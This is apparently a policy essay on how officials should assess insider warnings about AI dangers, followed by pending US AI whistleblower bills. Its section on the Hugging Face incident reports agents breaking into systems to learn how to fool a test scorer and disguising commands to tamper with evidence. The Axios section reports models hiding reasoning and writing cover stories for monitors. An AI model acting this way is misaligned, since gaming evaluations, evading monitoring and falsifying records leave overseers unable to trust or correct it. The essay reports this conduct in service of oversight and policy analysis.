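Suppose the engineer's report about the suspicious log reaches a lawyer in the California Attorney General's office. The lawyer has only the engineer's account and has not seen the company's records.

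| Question | Why it matters | The engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Could the source have seen the evidence? | Someone without access is guessing or repeating | Yes. She maintains the test machines |
| Did she see it herself? | Details get lost or added in each retelling | She saw the entries and the gap, but only infers an escape |
| Is it specific? | Names and times give an official something to look up | Yes. She gives the machine, the night and the missing hours |
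| Does anything independent support it? | Two people rarely make the same mistake separately | Not yet |
| What does she gain if people believe her? | A strong motive is a reason to check more carefully | Little, though she has a disagreement with her manager |
| Can anyone check it? | Without a check, a credible claim can stay unresolved for years | Probably, if the company kept its other network records |

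A source who gives a specific date takes a risk that a source who speaks only of "serious problems" avoids, because a false date is easy to expose. Specific detail still does not prove a report true, since a liar can invent it.

An employee's motive usually gets more attention than it deserves. A resentful employee may be the one who looked hard enough to find the problem. Her resentment matters while a lawyer has only her word, but it hardly matters once the lawyer can check her claim against network records.

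Some claims are impossible to check even when the source is honest and well placed, such as Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's chatbot was sentient. A recipient can set such a claim aside without accusing the source of lying.

### From a report to a probability

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a single report should change the lawyer's mind. Suppose that before hearing from anyone, the lawyer puts the chance of a recent escape at such a company at 2%, and that a report like the engineer's is ten times as likely if a model has escaped as if it hasn't.

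Suppose a model has escaped in 20 of 1,000 situations like this one. If half of the escapes lead to a report, the lawyer receives 10 true reports. If 5% of the other 980 situations also lead to one, because ordinary faults can look like escapes, the lawyer receives 49 false alarms as well. Of the 59 reports, 10 are true, so the chance that this one is true is about 17%. The engineer's own estimate may differ, since she knows how often such gaps appear.

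Suppose a second employee, who has never spoken to the engineer, reports strange traffic on another part of the network. If this report is also ten times as likely after an escape as otherwise, about 5 of the 10 real cases would produce both reports, compared with about 2.5 of the 49 false alarms. The probability of an escape rises to about 67%.

A colleague who heard the engineer's story at lunch and repeats it to the lawyer adds almost no evidence, because he would probably have repeated it whether or not it was true. Even if he were 10% more likely to repeat a true story than a false one, the probability that the claim is true would rise only from 17% to 18%. A second engineer who read the same faulty log also adds little, since one broken clock could have misled both engineers. The lawyer should therefore ask each source what they saw, on which system, and whether they have discussed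 it with the others.

An inquiry that costs $200,000 and could avert a $50 million loss is worth opening if the chance of averting that loss is above 0.4% ($200,000 divided by $50 million). At 17%, the expected saving is about $8.5 million, more than 40 times the cost. If only one inquiry in ten would find the problem in time, the threshold rises to 4%, and the engineer's report, at 17%, is still well above it.

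Stopping the company's tests requires stronger evidence than investigating the claim. If a halt would cost $15 million, it makes sense only when the claim is more than 30% likely to be true, so the engineer's report alone would not justify one, but two independent reports would. Recipients can easily confuse the two decisions and dismiss a report because it doesn't justify a halt, when they only had to decide whether to investigate.

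This method is weak because nobody has good figures for AI. If a report were only three times as likely after an escape as without one, one report would give a probability of about 6% and two would give about 16%. The inquiry would still be worth opening, but the halt would not be justified even after two reports. The case for an inquiry therefore depends much less on the guessed figures than the case for a halt does.

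The example also makes the decision look easier than it is. The 2% starting estimate is already above 0.4%, so by this reasoning the lawyer should inspect the company even if nobody has complained. In practice the office has few investigators, and each inquiry takes them away from others, so the probabilities are most useful for ranking reports.

### Procedures in other fields

An employee of a US intelligence agency who wants to tell Congress of an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse involving classified information, can take it to the intelligence community's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

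In the best-known case, an intelligence officer filed a complaint in August 2019 about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine, which the officer had not heard. The inspector general took the full 14 days allowed and found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. In September, the White House published its own record of the call, which confirmed the complaint's main account of what Trump had asked for.

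An earlier version of the inspector general's complaint form told staff that he could not find a concern credible without reliable first-hand information, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019). Applied strictly, that rule would have excluded an account that a record soon confirmed. The 14-day limit is worth copying because it forces an early decision on whether a claim deserves attention, without requiring anyone to decide whether it is true. But a deadline is little use if a senior official can hold the complaint back afterwards, as this case shows.

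The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a procedure built around unconfirmed claims. It defines an allegation as a statement of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established", as quoted in its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. A board of managers decides how to check each allegation. The staff can inspect the plant, ask its operator for an explanation or open an investigation. They then write to the person who raised the concern with the result.

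A cluster of reports can be informative. The NRC received 21 allegations about the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida in 2024, up from four in 2023, according to its *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Some alleged a "chilled" work environment, in which staff are afraid to raise safety problems, and the NRC confirmed that one existed in the plant's operations department. Such a rise could also come from one angry group of colleagues, so the agency was right to investigate the allegations rather than rely on their number.

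NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation does not try to establish whether each report is true. It grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974 that killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and survived, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. Analysts read each report, may call the sender with questions, then remove the names and look for patterns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

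A system like NASA's would suit AI near misses, which companies may never have to report under SB 53. But removing names protects a pilot much better than an AI researcher, because thousands of crews fly the same aircraft and only a handful of people may have tested a particular model. The NRC's approach would be harder to copy because it relies on inspectors stationed at every operating plant, who can look at a valve the same week someone complains about it. No government has inspectors inside an AI company. METR's six staff at Anthropic are probably the nearest equivalent.

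### How often insiders are right

Nobody appears to have measured how often warnings from AI staff prove true. Figures from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allow a rough comparison with another safety-critical industry. The agency received 233 allegations from January 2022 to June 2026 about the 21 reactor sites alphabetically between D.C. Cook and Palo Verde. By January 2026 it had confirmed at least one concern in 34 of those allegations, or about 15%, according to NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*.

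The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 233 allegations arrived too late for the agency to have checked them. An allegation that wasn't confirmed may also still be true. Even so, it seems that most allegations don't lead to a confirmed problem and that the NRC still considers the programme worth running. By the arithmetic above, it would be worth running even if a much smaller share were confirmed.

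Studies of corporate whistleblowing are larger but measure other things. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed smaller companies and weak cases, and read about 800 news items for each remaining fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

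This supports the claim that insiders see what official monitors miss. But the 17% is the share of frauds that an employee exposed, and a recipient needs to know what share of employees' reports are true. The study can't supply that share because it began with alleged frauds that had already come to light, so it includes no warnings that came to nothing. The 17% matches the figure in the invented example only by coincidence.

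In the same study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, against 14% in other industries. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards had not increased the number of frivolous lawsuits. Lawsuits are expensive to bring, though, so the finding may not apply to false alarms on a hotline that anyone can call for free.

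Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, had access to nearly two million reports from the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In an earlier draft, which they summarise in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies that used their hotlines substantially more than average (one standard deviation) paid about 20% less in legal settlements over the next three years.

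The authors think reports let managers fix problems early. That is plausible, but a well-run company might both encourage reports and get sued less. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8% concerned workplace safety, so the results may not carry over to claims about AI models.

Managers were 47.7% more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, but "nearly twice as likely" according to Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) ran experiments to find out why, in *Not just hearsay and rumor*. Managers tended to suspect that people reporting their own experience were acting out of self-interest, and assumed that people would pass on someone else's problem only if it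 was genuine.

Those experiments also weaken the original result, because managers decided whether a report was confirmed and they trusted second-hand reports more from the start. Second-hand reports may be more accurate, or managers may just check them less critically. Either way, there is no good reason to reject hearsay outright. An official who receives a second-hand report about an AI model should ask the source whether the person who saw the evidence would be willing to talk.

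Anonymous sources may face the opposite bias, but it would be unwise to rely on the study that reported it. Jacob Rose and James Hunton reported that members of corporate audit committees were less likely to believe anonymous sources, according to *Study shows anonymous whistle-blowers less likely to be believed* (2010). In 2014 Hunton's university concluded that he had fabricated data in two other papers, and journals have since retracted more than 30 of his articles.

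### How METR tested the Hugging Face story

METR's inquiry into the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the most detailed outside test so far of claims about an AI incident. OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's evidence suggests a different motive.

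The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. They believed that the automated scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

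The investigators' two main sources of evidence were the messages that the agents had left for one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could have missed agents that behaved in unexpected ways. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board.

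METR then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to test whether a company has handed over a fair sample, and officials could copy it. But the messages and the transcripts both came from OpenAI. METR noticed no sign that anyone had edited the transcripts, though it had to take the company's word that they were complete.

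The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, disguising commands as other commands in at least 96 transcripts. The disguised commands that METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. The system under investigation in an AI incident may therefore have altered its own records, a problem that accident investigators rarely face.

The inquiry had other limits:

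- It covered seven agreed questions and, in practice, one week. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, so METR could not test the claim by two employees that executives had ignored their warnings about monitoring.
- The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.
- They had six days and more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case it described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.
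- OpenAI could remove non-public information, and allowed METR to publish only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning word for word. METR states that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

To its credit, METR also admits that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. An official with legal powers would not depend on such invitations. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers should weigh this motive as they would any source's.

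METR's account of what the agents did seems reliable because it rests on two large sets of records that mostly agree. It is weaker on why the models behaved as they did, since its scope excluded how training had shaped them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more of the two-month episode, and the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

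The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, and the company provided that computing for free. This is twice the cost of the whole inquiry in the invented example, and would raise the threshold there from 0.4% to 0.8%. Even at that threshold, cost is not a strong reason to leave a plausible report of a serious incident unexamined.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios published a claim that is much harder to test. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources also described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people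 monitoring them.

Axios cites an impressive number of sources, but its two dozen accounts may amount to only a few separate observations of the models themselves. Axios describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, which could include people who ran the tests and people who heard about them from friends. Their accounts are not independent, because staff at the two companies read the same research and talk to each other, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Treating them as 24 independent witnesses, each ten times likelier to speak if the claim were true, would raise the odds that the claim is true by a factor of 10 to the power of 24, which is far too much.

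They are much better evidence of what staff believe, since employees know their own opinions. But two dozen people out of thousands can't show how common the fear is. The nearly 400 OpenAI employees who signed July's call to slow AI development are better evidence that concern is widespread, although people could sign it without thinking that a particular model was unsafe.

The sources' motives don't give much reason for doubt. They had good reason to stay anonymous after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Many AI staff hold shares in their companies, so alarming news is likely to cost them money. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the morning the story appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though the story may not have been the cause. Some sources, however, may want to win an internal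 argument about whether to keep training new models, which would give them reason to describe the tests as alarmingly as possible.

Some of the relevant facts are public. In August, Sam Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were misaligned to varying degrees, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

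A company's decision not to release a model does not prove that anyone thought it dangerous. Anthropic disclosed in August that staff were making heavy use of a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. But the company described Model 2 as one of many experimental versions that it never meant to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

Neither company's published reply denied the central claim. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. The first point is important because the Hugging Face breach came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

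| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many staff think the unreleased models can't be released safely | An anonymous survey, run by an outsider, of everyone who has worked with those models | The same survey finding that only a few think so |
| The models are hard or impossible to control in tests | Dated incident logs showing that models got past controls the company expected to hold | Complete logs showing that the controls held, checked by outsiders as METR checked its sample |
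| The models hide their reasoning | Repeated tests in which a model's written reasoning leaves out what actually drove its answer | Outsiders running such tests on the same models and rarely finding a mismatch |
| Executives will put profit before safety | A release that went ahead over a documented safety objection, without new safeguards | Several costly delays or cancellations after such objections |

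A year without a disaster would not refute any of these claims, since a company might have kept its dangerous models contained. The claims about Anthropic should be the easiest to check, because METR's staff there can already see much of what the company's own risk assessors see. If they reported finding no loss of control in the logs, that would be strong evidence against the most alarming part of the story, at least for Anthropic.

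Lawmakers responded before anyone had done such checks. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development. Senator Brian Schatz described the alarm as "nearly universal", a stronger claim than Axios made. A senator's post or another outlet's rewrite of the article adds no evidence.

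Sanders wanted a pause well before November and has other arguments for one. The Axios report doesn't justify a pause by itself, but it easily justifies an inquiry. Kelly's examiners could look at the logs, and Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear directly from the employees. In private interviews, committee staff could ask each person which model they worked on, which test they saw and who else was there. They would soon find out how many of the two dozen had seen a model get out of control and how many had heard about it secondhand.

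## Proposed federal protections and the objections to them

A single federal statute could close many of the gaps in American law that the engineer's case exposes. A candidate bill has been before Congress since May 2025 but has not passed.

### The progress of the Grassley bill

Republicans Chuck Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate with Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. According to the U.S. Congress's record, the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he can't schedule a vote on his own bill. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee.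 The employment law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, thought bipartisan support would help the bills but budget negotiations could sidetrack them.

Grassley has since tried two ways to bypass the committee. Sayidali and colleagues call the June 2026 amendment to the annual defence bill the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill at the start of December. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push to add chip export limits to it, but there appears to be no public report on whether the whistleblower text will survive.

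The bill also remained pending after Grassley's late-September request for unanimous consent, which any senator could block. Nobody appears to have named an objector, which is not unusual because senators can object privately through their party's leaders before a request reaches the floor.

Other AI bills failed in the same way that month after senators openly objected. On 16 September Republican Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill to require developers to build in an emergency "kill switch". Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican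 objection*. Neither case shows who, if anyone, objected to Grassley's bill. Whistleblower bills can pass this way, though. In May the Senate approved one for federal contractors' staff without objection, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session starts on 3 January, it lapses and its sponsors must introduce it again. Coons and Schatz will then be in the majority and Grassley in the minority.

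### Do the larger AI bills protect staff?

Several broader bills would regulate AI developers directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It included whistleblower protections, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They then split it into separate bills. Eleven had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

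The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. A summary by PRIA, a service that explains bills to the public, lists a confidential way to report critical safety incidents but no protection for employees who report (PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*). Trahan published a revised version in November.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare that revision with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. In their comparison, they do not mention protection for staff in any of the three.

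| Bill | Status, early December 2026 | Protection for staff who report | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending since May 2025 | Detailed | None |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split up | Included in the draft | Duties on large developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised in November | None in PRIA's summary of the July text | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
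| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None reported | The Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Newly proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | None reported | Developers would need approval before releasing a model |

Some of these bills may still protect staff, because summaries can leave out a short employment clause. On present evidence, though, Congress has one detailed bill that would protect people who report dangers and three that would let officials act on those dangers. A smaller package, the American Leadership in AI Act of April 2026, also includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

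The choice of regulator would also affect who is protected. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and as federal employees they would probably have the protections civil servants already have. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely instead on independent organisations, whose staff, like METR researchers today, would have no clear claim against a developer that retaliates. This gap may soon affect more people, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

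### Gaps in the Grassley bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to amend it. Their critique is the most detailed so far, and most of their proposed amendments copy an existing law.

| What the bill lacks | Proposed fix | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on discouraging reports before anyone makes one | Forbid companies to impede reports, including through confidentiality agreements | SEC Rule 21F-17 |
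| An early court order | Let officials seek an injunction once they have reasonable cause to suspect retaliation | California's Labor Code |
| A protected route to the public | Protect public disclosure if official routes have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious | Laws outside the United States |
| Cover for reports that a company broke a state AI law | Add state AI laws, and add state officials as recipients | The law for federal civil servants |
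| Cover for outside evaluators | Protect anyone to whom a developer grants access under a written agreement | Laws for contractors' staff |
| Cover for people who help a whistleblower or refuse an unlawful order | Add both to the list of protected acts | The law for federal civil servants |
| A clear rule on equity | Count shares and similar pay in back pay | None cited |
| Security for staff on work visas | Treat withdrawing a visa petition as retaliation, and let the person stay and work while the case continues | The POWER Act, itself only a bill |
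| Penalties for the company | A fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation | None cited |

The ban on impeding reports seems the most valuable of these, and it would serve Grassley's purpose. Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* reports his complaint that secrecy agreements stop people "coming to Congress to talk about it", but his bill would not penalise a company for keeping such terms in its contracts.

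Whether back pay includes equity matters almost as much. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court left out the equity, "double" back pay would return only 86% to 112% of what such an engineer had lost, which would roughly compensate her but barely punish the company.

The proposed fix for evaluators is needed, but one precedent cited for it is weaker than it looks. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers the staff of a public company's contractors. But the employees in that case were suing their own employer, while METR's staff need protection from METR's client. The contractor bill that the Senate passed in May is a closer parallel, since it deals with reprisals that an official of the client, the federal government, orders against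 a contractor's employee.

The lack of an early injunction may matter less than the critique suggests, because the airline procedure that the bill borrows allows early reinstatement. An injunction could still help before a dismissal takes effect, or when somebody's visa is threatened.

Gitau and colleagues also object to the bill's requirement that an employer have failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger. They point out that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by citing any response, however superficial. They are right, because an employee like the engineer with the suspicious log can't see how her company responded. If Congress dropped the requirement, her protection would depend on what she knew about the danger.

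The proposed criminal penalties go too far. Wilful retaliation would carry up to one year in prison, or up to five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security. Protecting such reports is one of the bill's main purposes, so the five-year maximum would often apply. A manager facing that risk might refuse to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern. A fine based on revenue would deter the company more directly. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, a 1% fine would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum administrative penalty for retaliation.

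### The case for a federal law

Supporters start from the claim that insiders are the first to notice dangers. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI calls engineers and researchers "the first to spot dangerous vulnerabilities or safety gaps". This is hard to dispute for unreleased models.

They add that the worst risks often involve no lawbreaking, while most federal protection for private-sector staff covers only particular kinds of wrongdoing. This is true today, but it would become less true if Congress passed one of the regulatory bills, because more unsafe conduct would then be illegal.

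States can fill only part of the gap. New York and Illinois already protect reports of danger, and other states could copy them. But protection now depends on where an employee works, and California, home to most of the leading American developers, protects reports of lawful dangers only when certain safety staff make them. Winshell reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility. Only Congress can extend the federal trade secret immunity to confidential reports of lawful dangers, and it could do so by adding one sentence to the bill.

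The last claim is that Congress should act before a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues observe that Sarbanes-Oxley followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. A law written before a crisis is more likely to aim at the wrong problem, because legislators don't yet know what will go wrong. That risk seems modest here because OpenAI's exit agreements and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach already show how companies can discourage or disregard reports.

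Together these claims justify a federal law that protects reasonable reports to employers, officials and Congress, but they are not enough to justify every proposed amendment.

### Objections and replies

No senator, company or trade group appears to have argued publicly against the Grassley bill itself. The closest opposition has been to similar or broader laws. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have reportedly lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions. In February 2026 the White House said in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but it was rejecting the whole bill. Most of the objections below therefore have no named advocate in this debate, though employers have raised some of them against other whistleblower laws.

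**Overlap with state law.** A federal law could subject a company to two sets of rules for one dismissal. Employers already manage this, since Sarbanes-Oxley and California Labor Code section 1102.5 can cover the same report. Retaliation bans also don't regulate how a company builds its models, so a federal ban and a state ban rarely conflict.

The more serious problem is how the bills would interact. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Employees could no longer report breaches of those rules, but the Grassley bill would protect them if they reported breaches of the federal rules that replaced the state ones. Trahan's revision would keep stronger state laws, which makes it more important to also protect employees who report violations of those laws.

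One objection is that weak reports could flood agencies that have few AI specialists, leaving officials to spend their time on misunderstandings. The Securities and Exchange Commission has had a severe version of this problem, with two people sending more than half of its tips in one year. But the SEC accepts tips from anyone and pays rewards, while the Grassley bill offers no rewards and protects only a company's current and former staff and contractors.

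Nuclear power is a better comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures for 21 reactor sites average about two and a half allegations per site per year. If each AI company generated ten times as many, officials would receive about one report per company every two weeks. They could handle that number if they ranked reports by how specific and checkable each one was.

The objection that disclosures could leak valuable designs has the clearest backing, because AI companies have made it themselves. It has little force against the bill as drafted, which protects reports to managers, officials and Congress but not to the press. It has much more force against the public route that Gitau and colleagues propose. Their proposal excludes classified information, but most company secrets are not classified. Congress could protect a public statement that a danger exists while excluding model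 weights, architecture and unfixed security holes. Even so, the public route is the amendment most likely to turn companies against the bill, and losing the rest of the bill over it would be a mistake.

**Cover for ordinary workplace disputes.** Employers worry that staff will file safety reports to head off dismissal. This objection has more force against the proposed 90-day presumption, because the company would have to disprove a link between the report and the dismissal. However, California already has that presumption, so many AI employers are subject to it now. Some people will still misuse the law, and companies will sometimes pay to settle weak claims, but the cost is probably small compared with what they spend on staff.

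The Institute for Law & AI criticized SB 53 because officials may have no power to act on a protected report. The same criticism applies to the Grassley bill. A manager or a congressional committee could act on a report, but neither has to, so the protection is of little use without a regulator.

The regulatory bills would supply the missing power, though slowly. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. But its emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, and a warning from staff may be the quickest way for the Commerce Secretary to learn that one is needed. Congress should therefore include staff protection in whichever regulatory bill it passes, instead of leaving it to a separate bill that a single senator can block.
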